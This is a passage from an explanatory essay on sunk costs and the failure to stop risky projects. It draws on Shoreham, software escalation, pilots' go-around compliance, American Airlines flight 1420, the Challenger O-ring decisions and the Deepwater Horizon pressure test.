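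Continuing a project can also provide information. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of working, and a $1 million test will show whether it does. A working product would earn $10 million after another $2 million of development. Committing to both the test and development at the outset loses $1 million on average, since the company spends $3 million for a 20% chance of $10 million. Paying for the test and developing the product only if it works gains $600,000 on average. Economists call this advantage option value.

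But the company has to be willing to stop when the test fails. Each time it goes ahead with a failed product, it wastes $2 million, and if it does so after more than about 37% of failed tests, the option has negative value. An organisation that habitually overrides its stop conditions can't use option value to justify another round.

An organisation can also lose by stopping. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, argue that decisions to continue may depend on costs that arise only if an organisation stops, such as a contract penalty. A reputation for giving up may also deter partners. The British government privately regarded the supersonic airliner Concorde as a commercial disaster, but political and legal difficulties kept both Britain and France in the project. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that continuing was in the politicians'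 and officials' own interest at every point. If so, they acted rationally even though continuing wasted taxpayers' money.

Researchers distinguish reasonable persistence from the sunk cost effect by keeping future prospects the same and changing only the past. In one experiment, mother mice that had raised eight pups and then lost four defended the remaining four no harder than mothers that had only ever had four. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, let people earn a lottery ticket by working and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. 23% refused the swap, which information and option value can't explain. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

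An organisation can check whether sunk costs are influencing its decision by asking someone with no stake in the project's past whether they would buy the unfinished project for the cost of completing it. An argument for continuing, like a revised limit, is more credible if it was made before the bad news. People who are really waiting for information should be able to say which result would make them stop, and preferably will have written it down beforehand.

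### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the Shoreham nuclear power station, east of New York City, which was built but never went into commercial operation. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, it expected to pay $75 million. By the time the company gave up in 1989, the cost had passed $5 billion. *Vicarious Entrapment*, a later paper on escalation, puts the cost at over $6 billion.

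At first, the reasons for going ahead lay in the project itself. Demand for electricity was growing, nuclear power looked cheap, and the company planned to have the plant running by 1973. The company had little bad news to ignore at this stage, so there was little escalation.

During the 1970s, delays and design changes pushed the expected cost towards $2 billion, and psychological causes became more important. The managers had publicly committed themselves to the plant, had a growing sum to justify, and could keep telling themselves that it was nearly finished.

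The last stage was political. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around each nuclear plant. In February 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, sided with the county. The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at low power. By then the company had spent so much on Shoreham that writing off the plant might have bankrupted it. In 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1, and in return the state let it recover most of the cost through higher electricity prices. Ross and Staw treat getting out as a separate problem, and at Shoreham the company needed an outside party to make stopping affordable.

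Some people in the nuclear industry understood how useful sunk costs could be. Arkes and Blumer quote an executive who wanted companies to get plants well under construction before opponents could challenge their licences. He expected that nobody would stop a plant with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

Managers can ignore sunk costs and still keep funding a project they should stop. For example, a plant might be worth $1 billion once it runs. Every year the engineers say that another $300 million will finish it, and the managers approve the money because $1 billion is more than $300 million. After four years they have spent $1.2 billion, and the engineers are asking for $300 million again. The managers are right to leave the $1.2 billion out of the comparison, but they should have taken it as evidence that the engineers' estimates are far too low.

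### Software projects

This pattern is common in software, where it is hard to see how much work remains. A program can be "90% complete" for months because the last faults take longest to find. Information systems researcher Mark Keil and his colleagues surveyed auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. Of the theories they compared, the one that included the completion effect best distinguished these projects from the rest. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, by Desai and Chulkov, combined earlier research and sorted the causes into a rational model and an irrational one, so these overruns are not all errors of judgement either.

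*Cutting Your Losses*, by Keil and Montealegre, draws on surveys, case studies and published accounts to describe how organisations withdraw from troubled projects. Managers first recognise a problem, then re-examine the project, look for an alternative and carry out the exit. One case was Denver's new airport, whose automated baggage system worked so badly that it helped delay the opening by sixteen months. The city hired an outside consultant to assess the system and then paid for a conventional one as a backup, which allowed the airport to open in 1995. As at Shoreham, people found it easier to stop once they had an alternative.

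### From wasted money to danger

Most of these experiments asked people, often students, about imaginary companies in which nobody could get hurt. *Early termination of failing projects* (Meyer, 2012) adds that the experiments usually describe a simple project at a single point in time, whereas a real team lives with its decision for months.

*Wronging past rights* (2019) comes closest to testing whether the sunk cost effect extends to harm. People in its experiments were more willing to continue a futile action that harmed others when they had already invested in it. However, they were judging stories, which is very different from running a launch.

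In some ways the financial experiments probably exaggerate the pressure to continue. The aircraft company loses its whole investment if it gives up, but a safety stop is often only a pause. A rocket that misses its launch date can usually fly later, and an AI developer that has spent $1 billion training a model still has the model if it delays the release. The idea that a further loss hardly hurts after a large one is also much more convincing when the further loss is another million dollars than when it is the death of a crew.

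However, the bad news in the experiments is unusually clear, since nobody disputes that the rival's aircraft is faster and cheaper. A high sensor reading is easier to interpret optimistically, and even a little optimism can matter when the acceptable risk is low. If the organisation should stop at a 1% chance of disaster and the true chance is 2%, people with a lot invested need to underestimate it by only slightly more than one percentage point to carry on. Arkes and Blumer's students differed by seven points, but they were estimating the chance of commercial success, so it remains a guess that past spending distorts estimates of danger in the same way.

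## Why pilots continue approaches they should abandon

Airline pilots have a written stop condition for landing, and airlines can use flight data to measure how often crews obey it. Although their own lives are at stake, crews land from about 97% of the approaches they are supposed to abandon.

### The stabilised-approach rule

An aircraft that comes in too fast or too high may touch down late and run off the end of the runway, and one that comes in too low may hit the ground short of it. Pilots have little time to fix these problems near the ground, so airlines require the aircraft to be settled, or "stabilised", by a certain height. In 2000 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, recommended criteria that set this height at 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. At a typical descent of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft at 500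 feet is about 43 seconds from touchdown.

By then the aircraft must be on the right path and need only small corrections. Its speed must be between the reference speed for landing and 20 knots above it, and it must be descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. The wheels and flaps must be in their landing positions, the engines at a suitable power, and the checklists finished. If any of this is wrong, or goes wrong lower down, the crew must immediately go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. They can then try again or fly to another airport. The crew can still go around after touching down, until they deploy the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft.

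This rule leaves less to interpret than most stop conditions. Pilots can read the most important values off their instruments, and they must go around even if they are sure they could land safely.

### How often crews obey it

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Foundation, put the share of unstable approaches at 3.5% to 4% and found that crews continue 95% to 97% of them to a landing. In 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable and crews abandon roughly a dozen of those. The underlying analyses date from 2011 to 2013, so some airlines may have improved since. Airlines that tracked their own crews mostly gave similar figures off the record, although a couple said their crews abandoned nearly 100% of unstable approaches. The *ALG JSAIT Final Report*, by a joint team from US industry and government, found that 97% of approaches in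 the United States are stable, which agrees with the Foundation's figure for unstable approaches.

Unstable approaches are more dangerous than stable ones. The Foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, and found that 48% of landing excursions followed an unstable approach. If 4% of approaches are unstable, an unstable one is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. Boeing separately counted only aircraft that ran off the end and found that 32% had followed unstable approaches, which would make the ratio about 11. But excursions are so rare that a pilot can break the rule many times without having one.

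### What pilots and managers reported

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. In the previous five years, about half had both gone around from one unstable approach and landed from another, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots one of the two events to describe.

The pilots who landed saw much less danger than those who went around. Asked whether the approach had been risky or unmanageable, they averaged 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those describing a go-around. They also talked less about going around. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those describing a landing. Fewer than half of the pilots who landed had discussed going around at all.

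Fear of punishment explains little of why pilots continue unstable approaches. Among the pilots randomly assigned to describe a landing, 4% said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 45% said it reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach. They rated pressure from the company as one of the weakest influences on their decision and their own experience as the strongest. In the payoff model, these pilots faced a small penalty for stopping, but they also judged the risk of continuing to be small.

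These answers have some weaknesses. The events were about three years old on average, and the pilots knew how they had turned out. The researchers could randomise which event a pilot described, but not which approaches crews had continued, and conditions differed between the go-arounds and the continued landings. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction, affected 20% of the go-arounds and 13% of the continued landings. Water, snow or other contamination on the runway affected 12% of the go-arounds and 6% of the continued landings. The pilots who landed were therefore partly right to see less danger. Even so, they tended to agree afterwards that they had made the wrong decision.

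Pilots who continued approaches they should have abandoned had mostly landed normally, which may make it easier to continue the next time. Blajev and Curtis call this normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

Many managers did not know there was a problem. The project also surveyed 128 managers, and the 34 who estimated how often the industry's crews obey the rule gave an average of 20%, about seven times the true figure. Those who reported a rate from their own company's flight data gave an average of 44%. Some may have worked for unusually good airlines, but many airlines set their monitoring to flag an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, although the written rule usually requires a go-around for a single one. These airlines have in effect relaxed the limit without changing the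 manual. Few managers answered the survey, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more concerned about the issue than most.

### Flying into thunderstorms

Psychologists call this behaviour plan continuation, which means keeping to the original plan when changed conditions mean it should be dropped. Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, identified it as a common pattern in the decision errors of airline crews. In her account, the signs of trouble tend to be ambiguous and to build up gradually, so the crew can fit each one into the existing plan and underestimate the risk. Wanting to arrive on time makes this easier. The error seldom comes from comparing the old plan with a new one and choosing wrongly. It can also occur without anyone trying to justify past spending, as people do in sunk-cost experiments.

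Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied similar decisions by tracking aircraft instead of asking pilots. Their paper, *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, compares the paths of aircraft arriving in the Dallas area with weather data from about 60 hours of storms in 1997. The aircraft met stormy weather nearly 2,000 times, and their crews flew through it about two-thirds of the time and around it the rest.

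Air traffic controllers assumed, as a rule of thumb, that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or above on a six-level scale. This was roughly right more than 25 km from the airport, where crews flew through such rain in 26% of encounters. Within 25 km, they flew through it in 90%.

This resembles the completion effect seen in nearly finished projects, but crews also have practical reasons to behave differently near the airport. They have less room to turn and more work to do, and echoes from the ground make their radar picture harder to read. Turning away close to the airport also made routes much longer on average, while turning away farther out added very little distance.

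Crews were also more likely to enter heavy weather when following another aircraft. They flew through it in 56% of encounters if another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes, compared with about 26% otherwise. A safe passage by the aircraft ahead is some evidence about the storm, but it goes out of date quickly because wind shear can develop in the few minutes between two aircraft. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of following another aircraft, since traffic probably keeps using the routes where the weather looks easiest.

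Even beyond 25 km from the airport, crews whose flights were running more than 15 minutes longer than planned flew through heavy weather in 39% of encounters, compared with 18% for other crews, although the late group had only 36 encounters. Crews turned away from storms with frequent lightning in 60% of encounters by day but only 31% at night, even though lightning is easier to see in the dark. Rhoda and Pawlak could not explain this, but suggested that pilots may rely on how the clouds look. They found no significant differences between airlines.

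### American Airlines flight 1420

On 1 June 1999, two days before the date of Rhoda and Pawlak's report, an American Airlines jet from Dallas crashed while landing in a thunderstorm at Little Rock, Arkansas. According to Code7700's *Case Study American Airlines 1420*, the flight was due to leave at about 8.28 pm and arrive at about 9.41, but it left at about 10.40 with 145 people on board.

As the aircraft approached Little Rock, the wind shifted, and the crew sensibly changed to a runway where they could land into it. They were already close to the airport, so the controller had to direct them away from it to line up. The encyclopaedia article *American Airlines Flight 1420* explains that the aircraft's weather radar covered only a narrow area ahead. For several minutes the airport was behind them, and the radar could not show the storm approaching it.

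The controller warned the crew that a second part of the storm was moving through. They were planning to land by sight, but at 11.44 pm the first officer reported that they had lost sight of the runway. The controller then cleared them to land using instruments, another routine procedure. By this point the crew also knew that the wind had changed and that there was a storm at the airport.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001), lists the runway change, the failed visual approach, the gap in radar coverage and the controller's warning among events that might not individually have required the crew to abandon the approach. Each required only a small change to the plan. But the crew also landed when the crosswind was above the company's limit, which was a numerical stop condition. The NTSB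 included their failure to abandon the approach in the probable cause.

The other part was a mistake with the spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown to press the aircraft onto its wheels so that the brakes can grip. The crew had not armed them to rise automatically and did not raise them by hand. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and crashed 24 seconds after touching down, killing the captain and ten passengers. The airline pointed out, in a statement carried in Breaking Travel News' *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, that the investigators considered the spoilers the most important reason why the crew could not stop in time. With the spoilers up, the same decision to land might have ended safely. But the NTSB also counted fatigue and the stress of trying to land in the storm as contributing causes, so the mistake was probably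 connected to the decision to continue.

AccuWeather's *Racing the Storm* reports that the airport recorded an 88 mph gust just after the crash, and that the lead investigator blamed "get there-itis". It also says that American Airlines had a vague policy on flying through thunderstorms and later adopted more specific guidelines. Flight 1420 was late, in the dark and close to its destination. Each of these conditions made crews in the Dallas study more likely to enter a storm, but one accident can't show how much each one mattered.

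### Whether the rule is too strict

Some go-arounds may be more dangerous than the landings they replace. Crews get little practice at them: a short-haul pilot flies one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. According to Blajev and Curtis, one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Go-around accidents are rarer than landing accidents but kill more people on average. The *ALG JSAIT Final Report* found that crews typically exceed more limits when they start a go-around at a point other than the one in the published procedure.

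If crews abandoned every unstable approach, go-arounds would become much more common. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on about 3 approaches in every 1,000 and continued about 39 that were unstable. Abandoning those as well would raise the total to about 42 go-arounds per 1,000. The rise would probably be smaller in practice, because pilots who expected to have to abandon an unstable approach would take more care to be stable in time.

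Waiting can also make a go-around more dangerous, because it leaves the crew fewer safe places to go. In several of the Dallas storms, severe weather filled the planned escape routes before landings stopped. When the first crew abandoned its approach, several aircraft turned sharply into storms with very heavy rain, wind shear and even microbursts, which are violent downdraughts.

Blajev and Curtis propose to meet the objection by lowering the height at which a go-around becomes compulsory. Under their draft guidelines, the aircraft should still be stable by 500 feet, but a crew that can fix the problem in time may continue to 300 feet, where they must go around if the aircraft is still unstable. They tested this height against an extreme case, an aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. US rules allow engines up to eight seconds to produce enough power for a climb,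 during which the aircraft would fall 200 feet, leaving 100 to spare. The draft is stricter on excess speed, cutting the limit from 20 knots to 10.

The proposal is stronger for including new calculations, made by people who are not under pressure to land a late flight. They also argue that pilots find the present rule unrealistic, but their own survey gives this only mixed support. In the random comparison, pilots who had landed agreed with their company's policy about as much as those who had gone around (4.2 and 4.3 out of 6). Crews who now continue below 500 feet might also continue below 300, where they need to react very quickly (Premium on Safety, 2020). The project's reviewers asked for a trial in normal operations before the Foundation adopted the change.

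### What airlines have tried

Blajev and Curtis recommend that every airline promise not to blame pilots for going around. This is sensible, but it can't achieve much by itself, because so few pilots report being reprimanded for going around.

Airlines also typically train crews that either pilot can call a go-around, so even a junior first officer can stop a captain's approach, though he may not feel able to. Pilots who had continued an unstable approach were more likely to say that the captain's authority had inhibited them. Blajev and Curtis therefore want the pilot who is not flying to announce at set heights, on every approach, whether the aircraft is stable. If he speaks only when something is wrong, his silence may mean that all is well, that he has not noticed the problem or that he is afraid to mention it. They also want him to repeat a warning until the other pilot corrects the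 fault or goes around. Automatic voice warnings can do the same job without relying on a pilot to speak up, and Blajev and Curtis think they could be the most effective remedy.

Collecting flight data has not been enough. About 91% of the managers surveyed worked for companies that analysed it, but 37% said they did not personally debrief every crew that broke the go-around policy. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set a target for compliance and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

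The report gives no before-and-after results for any of these measures. The most encouraging evidence comes from a couple of airlines that claimed nearly full compliance, but they spoke off the record and the report does not describe their methods. If their figures are right, ordinary crews can follow the rule almost every time.

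## How warning evidence is explained away: Challenger and Deepwater Horizon

The people in charge of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had to interpret an odd result before they could tell whether to stop, whereas pilots on an unstable approach can usually read from their instruments that they have broken a limit. Both groups settled on an explanation that allowed the work to continue. The Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people.

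### A backup that might not work

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup in case hot gas got past the first. NASA's 1977 requirements called for a backup in most of the Shuttle's systems, so that the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed.

A pressure test the same year cast doubt on the second ring. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, had expected the joint to tighten under pressure. The joint bent open instead, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, one warning of "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to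 either memo.

By December 1982, further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring might not seal once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure. The joint therefore did not meet the 1977 requirement. In March 1983, less than a week before the Shuttle's sixth flight, NASA waived the requirement for the joint. Two officials said NASA did so to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied that it was connected to the flight and recalled the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

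The paperwork listed a leak past the first O-ring as something that could destroy the Shuttle, but many managers still relied on the second. Glynn Lunney, who worked on the waiver as manager of the Shuttle programme, testified that he had expected the backup to work unless the parts fit badly.

### How the acceptable damage grew

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not give the problem a tracking number, and nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight.

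After two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared that figure with the 0.053 inches of erosion observed and described the margin as a factor of two and a half.

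So damage that should never have happened came to be treated as within a known range, and each safe return seemed to confirm that range. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, with people lowering their standards because "we got away with it last time".

Those safe returns were weak evidence of safety. A vehicle with a 2% chance of being lost on each flight would survive 24 flights in a row about 62% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 safe flights can't rule out a risk of 11% per flight.

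One of the precautions made the damage more common. Technicians checked each joint for leaks by pumping air into it, but the putty packed inside could hold the air back and hide a bad ring. NASA raised the test pressure so that the air would break through the putty. This tested the ring properly but left holes in the putty through which a jet of hot gas could reach the ring. As the pressure for the joints at the rocket nozzles went from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch (psi), the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection and kept the higher pressure, because otherwise they could not be sure that a ring sealed at all. The decision was defensible, but it gave them a harmless-sounding explanation for every new case of damage.

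### A launch constraint and six waivers

In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Gas had passed it and eroded the second ring too.

Mulloy responded by placing a "launch constraint" on the Shuttle. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the failed ring had passed its leak check at only 100 psi, a pressure at which the putty could have hidden the fault, and that technicians would now check every nozzle at 200 psi.

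This explained how a bad ring had got through. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, asked why anyone should trust the same kind of calculation for the joints between segments if the calculated maximum was so wrong for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and that technicians were already checking the joints between segments at 200 psi. He had put no constraint on those joints, and the failure of one of them destroyed Challenger.

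Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had made the same connection in July 1985. He wrote to his vice president that if this happened in a joint between segments, whether the joint held would be "a jump ball". Thiokol set up a task force in August. In October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with "HELP!" because other departments were holding up the work. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, but he told only his colleagues on the task force.

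In December 1985 Marshall wanted to close problems open for more than six months, and Thiokol's Brian Russell drafted a request to close the problem behind the launch constraint, although no one had fixed it. Asked why, he testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request. Because of the entry, nobody raised the constraint when managers reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and it had not done so.

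### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit, well below freezing, at launch on 28 January. The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, when the rings were at about 53°F and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Boisjoly had seen that the grease behind those rings had turned black. Thiokol had also pressed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint does at ignition, when the ring has to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

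On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA in a conference call. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When challenged to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

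Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until it was plain that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

Lund's testimony to the Rogers Commission is the best evidence of how the burden of proof moved. He was used to convincing Marshall that a motor was ready to fly. That night he was trying to prove that it would fail, and, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Feynman observed that no such proof could have existed. Five of the six joints between segments held on launch day, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been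 wrong.

Some participants remembered it differently. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, quote Russell, who recalled that the call felt like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in his right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. They reply that the extra risk was hard to deny because the boosters would be firing below the 40°F for which NASA had certified them. In their view, the decision makes sense only if NASA presumed that the flight would succeed unless someone showed otherwise. Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Lund, who changed his recommendation, described the same presumption.

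The 40°F figure could have served as a stop condition. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, raised it during the private discussion. Mulloy replied that it referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because that much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours in air at 100 below zero. Under Mulloy's interpretation, hardly any cold night in Florida could have broken the limit. His interpretation also meant that he had nothing to waive and, as he saw it, nothing to report. The launch director never heard about Thiokol's objection and testified that he would not have launched if he had. The Rogers Commission found that no one had invited NASA's safety staff to join the call.

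### The flights missing from the chart

Citing the flight at 75°F was an effective reply to the engineers because the discussion covered only flights with damage. Seven flights had damaged rings in the joints between segments. The coldest, at 53°F, had three damaged rings. Flights at 57, 58 and 63°F had one each, as did two flights at 70°F, and the flight at 75°F had two. Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo, reproduces a chart of these points from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The points form a rough U, with no obvious link between cold and damage. Cherry wonders whether people would have read the chart correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

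A link between temperature and damage appears when the undamaged flights are included. As the Rogers Commission pointed out, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than one in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

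Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. Here the form is

chance of damage = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT)),

where T is the temperature of the joint and the data determine a and b. A negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the joint gets colder. Most damaged rings still sealed, so the statisticians combined this result with an assessment of how damage could lead to disaster. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the expected launch temperature, and at about 2% at 60°F.

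On these figures, waiting for a warm afternoon would have removed most of the risk. But a 2% chance of killing the crew is still very high, so the joint was already dangerous and the cold made it worse. Much also depended on the burden of proof, because with the risk at 13%, even an engineer who had the whole analysis would have had to admit that the launch would probably go well.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because no Shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the estimate extends the curve 22 degrees beyond the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argue that this type of regression is inherently unsuited to extrapolating that far, and propose a method that also uses expert judgement. Thiokol's test with the metal plates was useful because it showed, without relying on the flight record, how cold could stop a ring from sealing.

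Edward Tufte, a writer on the design of charts, blames the engineers' presentation. Only one of the thirteen charts prepared for the call set temperatures beside damage, and Tufte believes that one good graph would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers did not know the temperatures of all the earlier launches, although they had tried to get them. If that is right, nobody hid the undamaged flights. Neither organisation had put the records together in the four years since the first damage, and the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare.

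### Broken rules or followed rules

The Rogers Commission treated the launch as a flawed decision made by particular people. It found that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Its report also has a chapter on pressures on the system. NASA had launched nine Shuttles in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. During the call or just after it, Mulloy apparently asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April to launch.

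Schedule pressure only partly explains the decision to launch. NASA had called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, but under the same schedule it argued its way past the engineers' temperature limit and launched the next day. The most likely reason for the difference is that NASA's launch criteria covered wind but not the temperature of the joints. Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. Mulloy is unlikely to have been trying to hide the problem, since he had imposed the launch constraint himself and had urgently requested a full history of the damage after the cold flight in January 1985.

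The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had set out to study misconduct and looked for broken rules. Quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls finding that the supposed violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The waivers, for instance, were a formal procedure NASA used routinely.

She found instead a process she named normalisation of deviance. The people working on the joint met each unexpected result with tests and calculations, judged the risk acceptable under the official procedure, and recorded the decision. Each decision became the starting point for judging the next result. An outsider would have seen the joint drifting further and further from its design, but the people involved saw each flight as only slightly different from the one before, which they had documented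 as acceptable.

Vaughan also thought that the organisation's ordinary routines hid information without anyone intending it. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Thiokol's analysis ran to 18 pages and discussed temperature. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page that did not mention it. In her account, the engineers lost the argument the following January because their colleagues expected numbers and the engineers had only physical evidence and a strong suspicion.

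Her claim about the rules goes too far. Marshall broke a written requirement by not reporting the launch constraint, as the Rogers Commission found. The six waivers also fit badly with Marshall's own definition of a constraint, which required reasons to believe that the problem would not occur. The managers had reasons to believe that it would occur and do no harm, which is a much weaker standard.

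Not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Ray objected from 1977, and by 1985 Boisjoly and Ebeling were alarmed. The managers with the authority to stop the flights were the ones who had grown used to it. The theory may also suffer from hindsight, since engineers accept many small anomalies that never hurt anyone, and sociologists don't write books about those cases.

Vaughan's account best fits the years up to 1984, when almost everyone accepted the damage and most decisions followed procedure. The Commission's account better fits the last seven months, because by then the managers had explicit warnings and a formal constraint. Replacing the managers could be enough if bad managers broke good rules, but not if competent managers followed the rules into disaster, because their replacements could do the same. NASA did lose another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage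 from falling foam.

### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon from its owner, Transocean, to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. By 20 April 2010 the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, and the operation cost about $1 million a day. The only remaining job was to seal the well so that a cheaper rig could bring it into production later.

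This meant the crew would replace much of the heavy drilling mud, whose weight had been holding back the oil and gas, with seawater down to 8,367 feet below the rig. The mud weighed 14.5 pounds a gallon and seawater weighs 8.6, so the swap would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,600 psi. The cement that contractors had just pumped into the bottom would then have to keep the oil and gas out.

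According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, set up by President Obama, there were already some reasons to doubt the cement. Halliburton, which supplied it, had tested the recipe in mid-April and found it unstable. Its staff then seem to have repeated the test after preparing the sample for twice as long, and the cement arguably passed. Halliburton finished pumping the cement before the second test would normally have ended. While preparing the well for cement, the rig crew had also measured a pressure of 340 psi where a contractor had predicted 570. BP's supervisor was concerned, but after switching pumps, he and the crew eventually concluded that the gauge was broken.

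BP also sent home a team that was waiting to examine the cement with acoustic instruments. The company was following a decision tree its engineers had drawn up beforehand, in which the choice depended mainly on whether any fluid had been lost during pumping. None had, but that was little evidence that the cement had sealed the well. The instruments might have missed the fault anyway, because they can't assess cement inside the very bottom of the pipe, and the oil and gas appear to have come up that way.

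The last check was a negative pressure test. The crew lowers the pressure in the well to what it will be after the mud is removed, lets any remaining pressure out through the drill pipe, closes the pipe and watches the gauge. The pressure stays at zero if the cement is holding and rises if something is leaking in.

The crew let the pressure out three times. Each time it climbed again after they closed the pipe, finally to 1,400 psi. Experienced members of the Transocean crew explained this as the "bladder effect". A rubber seal at the seabed separated the well from the mud still in the pipe above. They suggested that the weight of this mud was pushing down on the seal and squeezing the fluid underneath, and that the pressure reading therefore did not come from the oil reservoir.

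BP's supervisors decided to repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe running from the rig to the valves on the seabed. The pressure on the kill line stayed at zero for thirty minutes, while the gauge on the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. At about 8 p.m. they accepted the kill line's reading and declared that the well had passed. Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded.

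Both pipes led to the same body of fluid, so if the mud had been squeezing that fluid, the pressure would have risen in both. The zero reading on the kill line was therefore evidence against the bladder effect, and more likely came from a blockage in the line. James Dupree, a senior BP executive, later called the second result unsatisfactory as well, according to a congressional account quoted in emptywheel's *bp fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (2010). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) calls the bladder effect "facially implausible" and finds that the test clearly showed a leak. The National Academies trace the accident to the decision to go ahead despite repeated tests of this kind.

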